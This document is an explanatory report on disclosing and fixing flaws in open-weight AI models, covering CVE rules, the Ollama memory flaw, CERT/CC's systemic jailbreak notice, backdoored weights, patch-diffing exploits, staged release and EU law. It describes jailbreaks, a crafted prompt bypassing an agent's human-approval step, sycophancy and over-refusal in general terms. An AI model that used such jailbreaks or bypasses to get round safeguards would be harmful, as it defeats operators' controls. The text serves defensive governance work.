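The finder first sends the maker a report with enough detail to reproduce the flaw. The maker then triages the report by confirming that the flaw is real and judging how urgent it is. If the flaw is real, someone reserves an identifier for it from the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme, so that everyone can refer to it by the same number. During an embargo, the finder and the maker keep the details secret while the maker writes a patch, which in software means a correction to the program's code. The maker releases the patch with an advisory, and users install it. If the maker does nothing, the finder can publish after an agreed deadline.

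Many organisations can issue CVE numbers, including software makers, researchers and national response teams. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August, give the organisation closest to the product, usually its maker, the first chance to assign a number. If the flaw is already public and that organisation refuses or does not reply within 72 hours, a higher body in the programme decides whether the flaw should get a number. The rules leave the length of any embargo to the people involved.

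OpenAI (2025), which issues vulnerability numbers for its own products, aims to acknowledge a report within three business days and asks finders to keep the details private until a fix is in place. The usual disclosure deadline is up to 90days, which Google's Project Zero security team popularized, according to The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*. Automatic updates can make installation quick. Microsoft's Windows Autopatch service gets a patch to 90% of registered devices in seven days, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic study shows AI needs hours not weeks to build exploits*.

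### The Ollama memory flaw

A 2026 flaw in Ollama, a program for running downloaded models, went through most of these steps, though not in the usual order. Before version 0.17.1, Ollama did not check whether a model file's declared size matched its contents. If the file declared more data than it held, Ollama read past the memory set aside for it. The memory beyond that point could contain system prompts, access keys for other services and other users' conversations, and an attacker could retrieve them without logging in. *CVE-2026-7482* (CVE Program, 2026) rates the flaw's severity 9.1 out of 10.

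The security company Cyera found the flaw. It announced the flaw on 5 May, according to *Ollama Bleeding Llama and Windows Auto-Update RCE* (NewMaxx, 2026). The other dates come from the CVE record.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 February | The fix becomes public in Ollama 0.17.1 |
| 30 April | Echo, an outside company that can issue CVE numbers, reserves one |
| 4 May | The CVE record appears |
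| 5 May | Cyera announces the flaw |

The fix was therefore public in Ollama's code for 68 days before the CVE record appeared, under the title "ensure tensor size is valid" (a tensor is a block of a model's numbers). Attackers could have worked out the vulnerability from the change, while operators who wait for CVE records before updating had no sign that this update was urgent.

Cyera's *Bleeding Llama* (2026) estimated that the flaw potentially affected 300,000 servers. NewMaxx describes these servers as reachable by anyone over the internet, so the number does not show how many still had the old version in May. The US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no known exploitation when it assessed the flaw on 4 May.

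Once the record existed, operators could easily act on it. It lists every version before 0.17.1 as affected, so operators only had to check their version number. For those who could not update immediately, it describes three temporary protections, such as making Ollama reachable only from the machine it runs on. Other companies could use the same identifier when informing their own customers, as Red Hat did in *CVE-2026-7482*.

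Automatic updates would have helped, but NewMaxx advised Windows users to turn them off in Ollama because the updater had unpatched flaws of its own. Anyone who builds a system for pushing safety fixes to downloaded models would have to protect it against similar attacks.

### Who receives a report about a model

Ollama's maintainers could correct the program for everyone who used it, but often no single party is responsible for fixing a behavioural flaw in an open-weight model. In the invented Example-8B case, a customer who notices the chatbot's dangerous medical advice could report it to the pharmacy, the hobbyist, the fine-tuning company or the original developer. The pharmacy can switch the chatbot off but probably cannot retrain it, and although the developer can retrain Example-8B, it cannot change the pharmacy's copy.

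The right recipient for a report about Example-8B may also have no way to receive it, or may not accept that kind of report. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) found that 36% of AI companies had no disclosure channel. Ordinary security flaws were in scope in 90% of cases, but harmful outputs were in scope in only 45%, jailbreaks in 27% and made-up answers in 17%.

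Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) argued in *Coordinated Disclosure for AI* that AI needs its own version of the software disclosure process, because people were reporting harms ad hoc and AI flaws differ from ordinary software vulnerabilities. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) have since built a reporting system, described in *FLARE-AI*. They found five problems after comparing 12 existing systems and consulting 49 experts from 32 organisations, including AI developers, security coordinators and universities.

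| Problem | What the comparison found |
|---|---|
| Finding the right channel | Many AI researchers did not know which channels existed; only three systems accept anonymous reports |
| Knowing what is in scope | Some systems take only security vulnerabilities and others any incident, and they classify harms differently |
| Giving useful details | Forms have between 7 and 53 fields, but most have no fixed field for the model's version or how the reporter reached it |
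| Passing reports on | Eight systems coordinate with other organisations, but recipients do not share reports by default |
| Handling illegal material | Only one system gives guidance on child sexual abuse material, which can be illegal to hold whatever the reporter's intention |

Four of the 12 systems belong to Anthropic, Google and OpenAI and accept reports only about those companies' products. None of the 12 belongs to Alibaba, DeepSeek or Meta, whose open-weight models have many derivatives. Longpre and colleagues chose prominent systems rather than surveying every company, so those three may still have reporting channels.

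FLARE-AI lets a person fill in one form and send the report to several developers, coordinators and incident databases at once. The form can collect more kinds of information than any of the 12 systems, but only six fields are compulsory because earlier answers determine which later questions appear. The reporter can also download the report and send it privately. Software can read the report's format, so recipients do not have to retype the report.

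A report about Example-8B could reach the developer, the hub and CERT/CC together. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, CERT/CC staff review reports received through FLARE-AI and arrange disclosure with other affected companies where they think it necessary. This could help with flaws that appear in several companies' products. But someone would still have to find derivatives such as the pharmacy's, and submitting a form does not oblige anyone to make a repair.

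CERT/CC's handling of two jailbreaks in 2025 shows how difficult coordination can be even with well-known companies. Nearly the same wording worked on models from many developers. CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) lists eight affected services for one jailbreak and seven for the other. CERT/CC published on 25 April, 50 days after notifying most of the companies, 38 days after notifying Meta and 17 days after notifying X.

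DeepSeek was the only company whose statement appeared in the notice. DeepSeek called the problem a "traditional jailbreak attack" rather than a flaw in its architecture, and said it would keep improving its protections. Readers could not tell from the notice which services were safe. It lists DeepSeek as "Not Affected" by one of the jailbreaks, although its description includes DeepSeek among the affected services. It also records that CERT/CC received no statement from the six other companies, but reports that various vendors had provided statements and changed their services.

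The repairs were also for hosted services. DeepSeek, Meta and Mistral all publish weights, but the notice did not list any affected weight files or a corrected version to download, so people running those models at home learned that a jailbreak existed without getting a fix.

### Whether a jailbreak can have a CVE number

CERT/CC gave the two jailbreaks its own number, VU#667211, but the notice lists no CVE number. Years earlier, people at the centre had used a thought experiment to ask what would happen if flaws in machine learning received CVE numbers (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2021, *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems*).

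The CVE programme has not settled the matter either. Its AI working group surveyed members about which cases should get CVE numbers, and in January the CVE Board (2025) recorded "surprisingly mixed results". By October, the group had drafted guidance on issues such as unsafe model loading and prompt injection, in which hidden or hostile text makes an AI application do something its operator did not intend. According to the CVE Board's (2025) minutes from that month, the group thought most problems arise in applications rather than in the models.

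The programme's current rules have no specific provision for jailbreaks. They define a vulnerability as a weakness that someone can exploit to harm the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a product or its data, or as conditions that allow a breach of security policy. Organisations that issue numbers may not refuse one solely because the product uses AI, but they should not normally treat a way around an "inherently imperfect" detection or protection technique as a vulnerability. Safety training is imperfect in this sense because further training reduces jailbreaks without eliminating them.

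The rules suggest different answers for different kinds of flaw.

| Flaw | Likely to get a CVE number? | Reason under the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe code in a model file or loading program | Yes | It has a clear effect on security |
| Backdoor | Perhaps | The rules allow numbers for products that someone has modified to become malicious |
| Jailbreak | Usually not | Getting round an imperfect protection does not normally count |
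| Harmful default behaviour | Usually not | Bad advice does not in itself breach security |

These answers involve some judgement. The rules make an exception for a protection that is "fundamentally ineffective", and someone could argue that a model's refusals fit that description if one prompt defeats them every time. Under the rules, an issuing organisation that is still unsure after a reasonable effort should assign a number. If a developer decides that a jailbreak is a vulnerability, other issuing organisations should also agree.

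OpenAI's CVE policy covers security flaws in software it distributes but excludes jailbreaks, made-up answers and other behavioural problems, which it asks people to report through separate channels. OpenAI could therefore assign a CVE number to a bug in the code that accompanies gpt-oss-120b, but not to a prompt that gets past the model's refusals.

NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* makes the fullest argument for this position. NVIDIA asks whether the model has failed at its intended function in a way that breaches security, and whether a CVE number would help users repair that model. It answers no to both in nearly all cases. It compares a model to a database that an attacker reaches through a poorly secured website. The database works as designed, and the website's owner has to fix the site. NVIDIA makes a possible exception for deliberately backdoored weights,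 because they are a distinct set of files that people can identify and avoid.

Application flaws that involve language models already receive CVE numbers. For example, CVE-2026-78379, which appears in GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration*, concerns an Amazon toolkit for AI agents in which a crafted prompt could bypass the step that asks a human for permission to run code. Amazon fixed the flaw in version 0.8.5, so a user can check for the fix as easily as an Ollama user can.

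Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* comes closer to treating jailbreaks as a security problem. It compares a jailbreak to the exploitation of a software vulnerability, because both get round a restriction the maker set deliberately, and considers scoring jailbreaks by severity, as was done for Ollama's flaw, which was rated 9.1. A score could help an operator decide which jailbreak to deal with first, but speakers at a July forum summarised by the CVE Program (2026) pointed out that a CVE number alone would not. At the same forum, people who process CVE reports described growing numbers of duplicates and false alarms from AI tools. Adding a record for every new jailbreak prompt would increase their work and give most operators nothing to install.

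NVIDIA's argument is convincing for a jailbreak that works on nearly every model, but weaker for a flaw in particular weight files that have a tested replacement. If Example-8B 1.0 and 1.1 give dangerous medical advice and version 1.2 mostly does not, assigning the flaw a number would help people find and replace the older files. Since the flaw is not a security breach, a separate numbering scheme for AI flaws would suit it better than a broader definition of CVE. CERT/CC's VU number already partly serves this purpose, but its jailbreak notice would have been more useful with a list of affected and repaired weight files.

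Any such scheme would also need a rule for derivatives. CVE issuers assign one number to products that share the same vulnerable code, and separate numbers if the products don't share it or the issuer is uncertain. Example-8B's fine-tuned versions have different weights from the original but probably inherited its flaw. Separate numbers would be unworkable for a family as large as Qwen. It would be easier to maintain one number for the parent, with a list of tested derivatives.

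### A repair measured in percentages

Ollama's developers could find the faulty lines and add checks that a file matches its declared size. An outsider can read the new code and confirm that it blocks the bad files. Example-8B has no line that contains the medical advice, so the developer changes many weights and then measures how often the bad answer appears. Zafran's *No CVE, No Problem* points out that the usual classifications rely on a clear cause, steps that reproduce the problem and specific affected versions, whereas a model can answer the same prompt differently each time.

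This makes "fixed" harder to define. Suppose a repair lowers the success rate of a jailbreak from 30% to 2% per attempt. An attacker who can make k independent attempts succeeds at least once with probability

1 − (1 − 0.02)ᵏ

With 100 attempts, the chance of at least one success is about 87%. Real attempts are not fully independent, so the true figure may be higher or lower, but a determined attacker would still have a good chance. The operator can reduce that chance by limiting how often one user can try.

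The same reduction helps much more when the harmful behaviour is a default. If Example-8B's rate of dangerous agreement falls from 31% to 2%, about 94% fewer patients will get the dangerous answer when they raise the subject. Most will not ask 100 times, because they are not trying to get that answer.

Under the CVE rules, an organisation that issues CVE numbers may treat what remains after an incomplete fix as a new vulnerability. Nearly every fix to a model's behaviour is incomplete, so the same problem could keep receiving new numbers. A developer could avoid this by setting a target in advance, such as fewer than 1% harmful answers on a specified test, and keeping the report open until an outside tester confirms that the model meets it.

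Keeping an old version of software such as Ollama gives an attacker no access to servers that other people have updated, but an attacker who keeps an old model that helps with malware can go on using it even if every responsible operator has installed the fix. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes the misuse risk from dangerous open-weight models as irreversible for this reason.

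### What a published fix reveals

Attackers can use a published fix to find the flaw it repairs. In *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) define the patch gap as the period when a patch exists but some machines have not installed it, and they describe the patch as a roadmap to the bug. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) found that an open-weight model, GLM 5.3, could turn published Firefox fixes into working attacks before the fixes reached users.

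Mozilla had described those fixes as ordinary improvements without mentioning the flaws, according to KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026). The vague descriptions did not protect users, because the code changes still revealed the flaws. Such descriptions could also delay installation, since administrators have less reason to hurry an ordinary improvement than a security fix.

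How far this applies to AI models depends on the form of the fix. A new paragraph in a filter's written policy or a system prompt can describe the flaw in plain language. Someone who compares new weights with the old ones sees only changed numbers and cannot read off the prompt that caused the problem. When Google replaced the Gemma 4 12B weights, users could see that the files had changed but not why. A published safety adapter falls between the two, because people could reverse the direction it adds, as Han and Takahashi warned.

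New weights may become easier to interpret. Bulut's language model found most of the backdoors in full fine-tunes by reading a summary of the weight changes, although finding an unknown jailbreak would be harder. Still, a developer should not assume attackers will learn nothing from comparing two releases, especially if they can run both and automatically search for prompts the models answer differently.

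For models, the gap between releasing a fix and installing it also has no set end. Most Windows machines that use Autopatch get a fix within a week or so, so an attacker who takes a month to exploit a flaw has few of them left to target. A quantised copy of Example-8B on a pharmacy's server may still be running without the fix years later. If publishing the fix reveals the flaw, attackers can exploit it in that copy for as long as the copy runs.

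### Arguments for and against secrecy

The case for an embargo is strongest when the extra time lets somebody install a fix before attackers learn of the flaw. The developer of a hosted model can fix every copy in that time. The developer of an open-weight model cannot, and many operators will learn that they need a fix only when the flaw is made public. A longer embargo does not help those operators install the fix, although it may delay attacks.

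A simple calculation shows what matters. Suppose W copies belong to operators who will install a fix once they hear about it, and N copies belong to operators who never will. Let a be the average daily harm from each faulty copy while the flaw is secret, and b the extra daily harm from each faulty copy once the flaw is public. If the developer says nothing, the total is

a × (W + N)

If the developer publishes and the W operators install the fix, the total becomes

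(a + b) × N

Publication therefore does less harm when

a × W > b × N

Suppose 100 operators would install a fix and 300 never would. Publishing it reduces total harm only if the harm prevented per operator who installs it is more than three times the harm that publicity adds per operator who doesn't. This calculation leaves out the time installation takes, treats all copies as equally harmful and assumes the flaw stays secret without publication. Even so, it shows that a low installation rate alone doesn't determine whether to publish, because the answer also depends on how much harm the flaw causes without publicity.

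For Example-8B's medical advice, a is high because patients already receive the dangerous answer in ordinary conversations, and b is close to zero because attackers gain little by learning about it. The developer should publish as soon as it can describe the conditions that produce the answer, even before a fix is ready, because an operator can block questions about stopping medicines in the meantime.

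For a jailbreak that only one researcher knows, *a* is close to zero and *b* could be large, so waiting is better by this calculation. But other people may find the same jailbreak independently. The Decoder reports that security researcher Himanshu Anand believes the 90-day deadline rests on outdated assumptions, including that the first finder is probably the only one. Longpre and colleagues also note that people post many jailbreaks on social media. Once a jailbreak is circulating, secrecy mainly keeps the information from operators who would have used it to protect themselves.

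Publishing a flaw in an open-weight model may also do less damage than it first appears. Hostile operators with the weights do not need a jailbreak, so the extra harm comes mainly from members of the public attacking other people's chatbots. But the jailbreaks that CERT/CC described worked on models from many companies, so publishing a flaw in one developer's open-weight model could expose another's hosted service. The finder should also notify the companies whose services could be exposed.

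A developer can avoid part of the dilemma by privately notifying large hosts, which run models for many customers, before publishing. Suppose these hosts run 600 copies in addition to the 400 above, and need two weeks to install a fix. If the developer publishes immediately, attackers learn about the flaw while all 1,000 copies are vulnerable. If it tells the hosts first and publishes two weeks later, only 400 are still vulnerable. Waiting longer than that would lead to almost no further repairs.

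The developer could include the main packagers in the notice, so that quantised copies are ready on the day of publication. But every additional recipient makes a leak more likely, and small operators remain exposed while their larger competitors are protected. A short embargo with an end date fixed at the start limits both problems. If the details leak, continuing the embargo would only keep small operators uninformed.

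Experience with software and the reasoning above support a different approach in each situation, though nobody seems to have measured how embargoes affect harm from open-weight models.

| Situation | Best-supported approach |
|---|---|
| The flaw needs an attacker, nobody else seems to know about it, and no fix or temporary protection exists | Stay silent briefly, with a fixed date to reconsider |
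| The flaw needs an attacker, a fix exists, and a few hosts run much of the model's use | Tell the hosts and main packagers privately, then publish when they have had time to install it |
| The flaw harms people in ordinary use | Publish the flaw and any temporary protection at once |
| Attackers already use the flaw or its details are public | Publish at once, even without a fix |

The developer can leave the exact prompts out of the publication and send the working jailbreak only to people who will test the repair. For a backdoor, the developer can publish the checksums of the poisoned files and withhold the trigger. Withholding these details leaves W almost unchanged and reduces b, but independent researchers then have to ask for them before they can check that the repair works.

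There is little support for staying silent about a flaw indefinitely after releasing a fix. Ollama's operators could have updated in February if they had known that the release closed a serious flaw, and Mozilla's vague descriptions did not stop a model from finding the flaws in Firefox. A developer that replaces a model's weights without explaining why takes a similar risk, because attackers can compare the two versions while operators who have pinned the old one have no reason to switch.

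## Governance options for developers, platforms and governments

Updates to open-weight models "only work if downstream developers voluntarily adopt them", as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, wrote the framework with Z.ai, which makes the GLM models. Developers can reduce the number of fixes people need by finding more flaws before release. Model hubs and the makers of the software that runs models can get more operators to install later fixes, and governments can require some of these measures by law.

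### What a developer can promise

A support period is the time, ending on a published date, during which the developer will investigate reports about a version and issue fixes for it. The company that fine-tuned the invented Example-8B for pharmacies could then choose a model knowing how long it would receive fixes. The developer's workload depends on how often it releases models. A company that publishes a new version every three months and supports each one for a year has four versions to repair and retest at any time. With five years of support it would have twenty, which few developers would accept. But even a short support period is useful, and so is a clear statement that a model has no support, because operators can plan around either.

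A security contact costs much less. Thinking Machines, an American company that released the open-weight Inkling models in 2026, has one. Its *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* gives an email address, an encryption key and a promise not to sue people who test the company's systems in good faith. However, the policy excludes model safety issues, for which it gives a separate address. Someone who found that Inkling gave dangerous medical advice could write to that address, but without the same promise of legal protection. Developers may fear getting too many complaints about single bad answers. A structured form such as FLARE-AI's would help by collecting the details that make a report usable.

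Change logs need to cover safety as well as performance. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, compares the model with its predecessor GLM-5.2 on 16 benchmarks, but none measures how often either model refuses harmful or harmless requests. In a post on the model's page, *Safety Maxxed to oblivion*, the user GrizzlyBear5678 complained of sometimes being unable to get anything done. A single complaint is weak evidence of over-refusal, but an operator deciding whether to replace GLM-5.2 has no refusal rates in the card to compare it with. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers retest a model after any material change to its training, tools or form of release. Publishing the results would add little work.

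### Staged release

In a staged release, the developer lets people use a model while still controlling every copy, then publishes the weights. Z.ai did this with GLM-5.3, whose ability to find and exploit security flaws had grown faster than the company expected. On 14 August 2026, Z.ai said it would hold back the weights for two weeks of further testing and let only selected security partners use the model, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It published the weights on 28 August, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026).

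Staging helps because interest in an open model peaks almost immediately after release, so a flaw that somebody finds in the third week is already on many of the machines it will ever reach. If somebody finds it in the third week of a staged release, the developer can repair the model before publishing it, and nobody has to install anything. Suppose early users find half of the remaining serious flaws every four weeks. The share they find in t weeks is

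1 − 2^(−t ÷ 4)

This gives 29% for a two-week stage and 75% for an eight-week stage. The rate is invented, and a few security partners would probably notice a fault such as sycophancy more slowly than the general public would.

Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes several stages that a developer could use:

| Stage | What people can do | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
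| Selected defenders use a hosted model | Find weaknesses and repair their own systems | Change the model or end access |
| Vetted users fine-tune a hosted model | Build filters and show what further training brings out | Monitor use, keep safeguards on and revoke access |
| The public uses a monitored model | Reveal patterns of misuse | Repair the model for everyone |
| Anyone downloads the weights | Run or change the model freely | Publish a replacement |

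The second stage is especially useful for an open-weight model because people will fine-tune it after release. A model that looks safe when people can only prompt it may behave quite differently once they fine-tune it.

Staged release also keeps a model from people who could put it to good use. Axios reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a security breach after American models declined to help. A defender outside the selected group would not have had that option with GLM-5.3 during its first two weeks. Thinking Machines replies that the stages have to move quickly enough for defenders to benefit, but it has not yet settled what evidence should let a model move to the next stage or what should stop it. Without such conditions, a stage can become a fixed waiting period. Z.ai announced the length of its delay in advance and published the weights on schedule.

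Tse and colleagues present GLM-5.3 as an example of staged release. But staff at Z.ai, the model's developer, helped write the framework, which does not describe any flaw found during the extra two weeks of safety testing. The case shows that a leading open-weight developer can delay a release for such testing, but it is not evidence that two weeks is long enough.

### Dangers that no later fix can remove

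For some capabilities, better delivery of fixes would hardly matter. A criminal who downloads a model for hacking will not install an update that makes it worse at hacking. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to judge a model before release by what a well-resourced attacker could train it to do, even if the released version refuses to help.

One framework sorts models into green, yellow and red zones. A developer can publish the weights of a green model with ordinary documentation. A yellow model needs a restricted or staged release, and the developer should suspend the release of a red one. If a model turns out to be red after release, the remaining responses are measures outside the model, such as improving the defences of likely targets.

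A model's zone depends on where people will use it, who might misuse it, what it can do, and how well society could withstand the harm. The model crosses the threshold when the first three together outpace the fourth. But the framework has no scale for weighing these factors and relies on holistic judgment, so two companies could reasonably put the same model in different zones.

GLM-5.3 also shows why this judgment is difficult. It uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, and all of its gains came from later training. Its score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn software flaws into working attacks, rose from 24.4 to 54.4. Another organisation with enough skill and computing power might have made similar gains by training GLM-5.2's published weights, so a test of GLM-5.2 as released would have understated what people could do with it.

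Thinking Machines tried to allow for this by fine-tuning Inkling to comply with harmful requests. The altered versions did no better on dangerous tasks than open-weight models that were already available, so the company concluded that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk. This comparison is sensible for one release, but Tse and colleagues warn that small increases add up. If developers compare each new model only with the previous one, and each is 5% more dangerous, the total increase after ten models is 63%.

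Özcan and colleagues favour stricter release conditions for more advanced models, and suggest that in future some weights might go only to verified users. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* offers a partial counter-argument about the danger of AI systems seizing power. Closed models stay about six months ahead of open ones, so if they are aligned, meaning that they pursue the goals people intended, they would have that long to warn people about dangerous open models and prepare for them. Hedlin's *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (2026) reports that in July the UK AI Security Institute estimated the gap in cyber capabilities at four to seven months. Six months is enough to repair many important programs, but Astral Codex Ten treats human misuse, including bioterrorism, as the more troubling risk.

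The argument for acting before release is convincing for a model that would give substantial help with a biological attack, because one hostile operator may be enough to cause the harm. Later fixes can still help with other flaws, such as GPT-4o's sycophancy, which no capability threshold would have caught. *Public Safety*, part of a 2024 report by the US agency NTIA, also notes that publishing weights lets more people examine a model, find its weaknesses and make patches.

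### What hubs could do

Tse and colleagues see hubs and hosting firms as the main remaining place to control access after release. A hub's mildest option is to warn users. When a developer publishes an advisory, the hub could compare the listed checksums with those of every file it hosts and mark exact copies as affected. It could also mark known derivatives as "parent affected, not yet tested" and write to their owners. GLM-5.3's page listed 3 fine-tuned models and 37 quantised copies when it showed 410,074 downloads in a month, so one automatic message to each owner could help many more users.

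Many derivatives have no recorded parent, so the hub would not put warnings on them, and users might take the absence of a warning as a sign of safety. The hub could reduce this problem by labelling such models "ancestry unknown". Another problem is that a warning could be unfair to a derivative whose maker had already repaired the flaw, so makers should be able to post test results and have the hub remove the warning.

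A hub could go further and redirect downloads. Software that requests Example-8B 1.1 would get version 1.2, and anyone who wanted the old files would have to request them by their commit identifier. This would reach many inattentive operators without requiring them to read anything. It would also change the behaviour of working products without their owners' agreement, and a researcher repeating an experiment could get different results without knowing why.

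Redirecting downloads to a newer version is easier to defend if the developer approves it, the download program displays a message, and pinned versions stay pinned. Even then, a hub should redirect only between versions that use the same software and chat template. An adapter fine-tuned for version 1.1 may load on 1.2 without an error but work badly.

Removing a model makes most sense when its files are designed to harm users, as with malicious code or a deliberate backdoor. For other flaws, mirrors will probably appear, as they did for WizardLM-2, and deletion removes the page where people could find a warning. A hub could instead keep the page, its advisory and the checksums, and release the files only to researchers who ask for them. This could reduce casual use, though it would not stop determined users.

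All of these measures give a hub more power to decide what counts as a flaw. If a hub redirected DeepSeek-R1 users to Perplexity's or Huawei's version, everyone who followed the default would get a model that reflects that company's policy on Taiwan, and a government could order the hub to do this. Warnings carry less of this risk because the operator still chooses which version to run. A hub that redirects users or removes models should publish its reasons and let owners appeal.

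### Loading fixes by default

Programs such as Ollama and vLLM could install safety fixes automatically. At startup, the program would download a signed list of fixes and check it for the checksum of the operator's weights. If the list included an adapter for those weights, the program would load it, display a notice and record the change. Operators could turn this off with a single setting.

The main benefit is that the fix is applied more widely. In the invented coverage calculation for Example-8B, loading the adapter by default quadrupled the share of harmful answers prevented. The same mechanism could deliver a corrected chat template or a system instruction for flaws that do not need new weights.

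But an adapter's side effects also reach every user. Suppose a service handles 100,000 conversations a day, and in 100 of them the user mentions having decided to stop taking a medicine. The adapter reduces the rate of dangerous agreement in those conversations from 31% to 9%, preventing 22 dangerous answers. If it also makes the model refuse in 1% of the other 99,900 conversations, it adds 999 refusals, or about 45 for each dangerous answer it prevents.

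A pharmacy might accept that tradeoff, since a refusal is an annoyance and stopping a medicine can kill someone. A company using Example-8B to write code would get the refusals and almost no benefit. A default fix therefore needs to pass a stricter test for over-refusal than a voluntary one. The test should cover both ordinary requests and harmless questions that resemble the harmful ones. Han and Takahashi's adapter would have trouble passing, because it made the larger models they tested refuse more harmless requests.

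Default loading also makes experiments harder to repeat, because two people with identical weights could be running different fixes. The program can solve most of this by saving checksums of the weights, adapter and chat template with each result, much as scientists already record software versions, and by letting people lock that combination.

A more serious objection is that anyone who took control of the list could change the behaviour of thousands of models at once. Ollama's updater for Windows had unpatched flaws in 2026. To reduce this risk, the program could refuse any adapter not signed by both the model's developer and an outside tester. It could also let operators choose whose list to follow, so that the maker of one popular program does not decide for everybody. The mechanism is meant for people who would want the fix if they knew about it, not for hostile operators, who will turn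 it off.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act has imposed duties on providers of general-purpose AI models since August 2025. The European Commission generally counts a model as general-purpose if its training used more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language or images from text. The duties depend on the model's risk and how its provider released it.

| Who | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Provider of a general-purpose model | Technical documentation, information for companies that build on the model, a copyright policy and a summary of the training data |
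| Provider of such a model under a free and open-source licence, without systemic risk | Only the copyright policy and the summary |
| Provider of a model with systemic risk, open or closed | All of the first row, plus evaluation, reduction of systemic risks, reports of serious incidents and cybersecurity |
| Someone who modifies a model substantially | A provider's duties, limited to the modification |

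The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. Below that level, it does not require a provider to repair a model after release. Training an eight-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens takes about 7 × 10²³ operations, so Example-8B's developer could learn of the dangerous medical advice and leave the weights unchanged without breaking the Act's rules for models.

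Under the EU AI Act, providers of systemic-risk models must keep reducing the risk. Article 93 also lets the Commission ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. For open weights, a recall would end only the official downloads.

According to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, a developer loses the licence exemption by charging for commercial use. Requiring personal data for access also counts as making money from the model, unless the data is used only for security. A developer who asks for email addresses to send safety advisories should therefore use them for nothing else.

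The Code of Practice explains how providers can meet these duties. Its safety chapter covers systemic-risk models and calls for safeguards that withstand attacks such as fine-tuning, taking into account how the provider releases the model. One example it gives is withholding the weights at first, so a staged release like GLM-5.3's would fit it well. But signing the Code is voluntary, and neither it nor the Commission's guidelines is binding, as the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains. The legal obligation to evaluate models and report incidents comes from the Act, although Tse and colleagues describe the Code as requiring both.

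### Could a safety adapter make someone a provider?

Someone who changes another company's model becomes a provider if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's guidelines presume this when the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. A common estimate of training compute is six operations per parameter per token, so for Example-8B the threshold would be

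⅓ × 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 2.4 × 10²³ operations

Training a safety adapter on 10,000 examples of 500 tokens each, or five million tokens, would need at most about

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (5 × 10⁶) = 2.4 × 10¹⁷ operations

The adapter is a million times below the threshold, and an operator who only attaches it does no training. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, when they exceed the one-third figure. The legal blog Technology's Legal Edge reads the guidelines a little more cautiously in *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), treating the figure as a presumption and holding that whether a change is significant should be assessed case by case. On either reading, an ordinary safety adapter is very unlikely to make anyone a provider.

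The compute test also exempts people who remove safeguards, because removing refusals takes no more computing than adding them. Yet a model that will answer any request may be far more dangerous than the original. The case-by-case standard could cover such a change, but the FAQ gives people who make one little reason to expect that it will.

The original developer does not face this question when it reissues weights. The law firm Orrick explains in *EU Commission* (2025) that the guidelines treat further training by the original provider as part of the same model's lifecycle, however much compute it uses. The provider rules therefore don't give developers a good reason to leave a known flaw unfixed, although developers may have to update their documentation.

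### Cybersecurity and product liability in the EU

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act comes closest to imposing a general duty to issue updates. It covers software and connected devices sold in the EU, and most of its duties begin on 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will have to handle vulnerabilities for at least five years, or for the product's expected life if that is shorter. Where appropriate, they must install security updates automatically by default and give users an easy way to opt out. This is similar to the arrangement described above for safety adapters.

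It is unclear whether the Act covers a weight file on its own. The Act defines software as the part of an information system that consists of computer code, and weights are numbers that code uses. The case is clearer for a model inside a commercial program, because the program's manufacturer must deal with vulnerabilities in its components, including free ones, and report them to whoever maintains the component. A company that sells a chatbot would therefore have to provide the security update, even if it had downloaded the model for free.

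The Act also focuses on security, so a vulnerability has to be something that a cyber threat can exploit. That covers unsafe code and backdoors and may cover some jailbreaks, but it does not cover bad medical advice in ordinary conversation. The Act exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, so a hobbyist who shares quantised copies would normally have no obligations under it.

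The new Product Liability Directive may give the pharmacy's patients more protection. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, counts software as a product and lets people claim for injuries from defective products. Its introductory text mentions AI systems but excludes mere information from the definition of a product, so courts may have to decide whether model weights alone count as one.

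The directive does not oblige anyone to issue updates. But a manufacturer cannot defend itself by showing that a product was safe when sold if the defect came from a lack of safety updates it could have supplied. It may avoid liability for an owner's failure to install an update it offered. This gives developers a reason to publish tested fixes with clear notices. It also puts pressure on companies that sell chatbots, because they can be liable for a free model built into their product even when the model's maker is exempt.

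### China and the United States

China's main guidance on this subject comes from TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee. Tse and colleagues report that TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework calls on model providers and open-source communities to agree on shared rules, tell users about the risks and security responsibilities that come with a download, and state prohibited uses. They refer to version 2.0 of the framework in their text but cite version 3.0, of September 2026. The duties they describe are more about informing users than fixing models.

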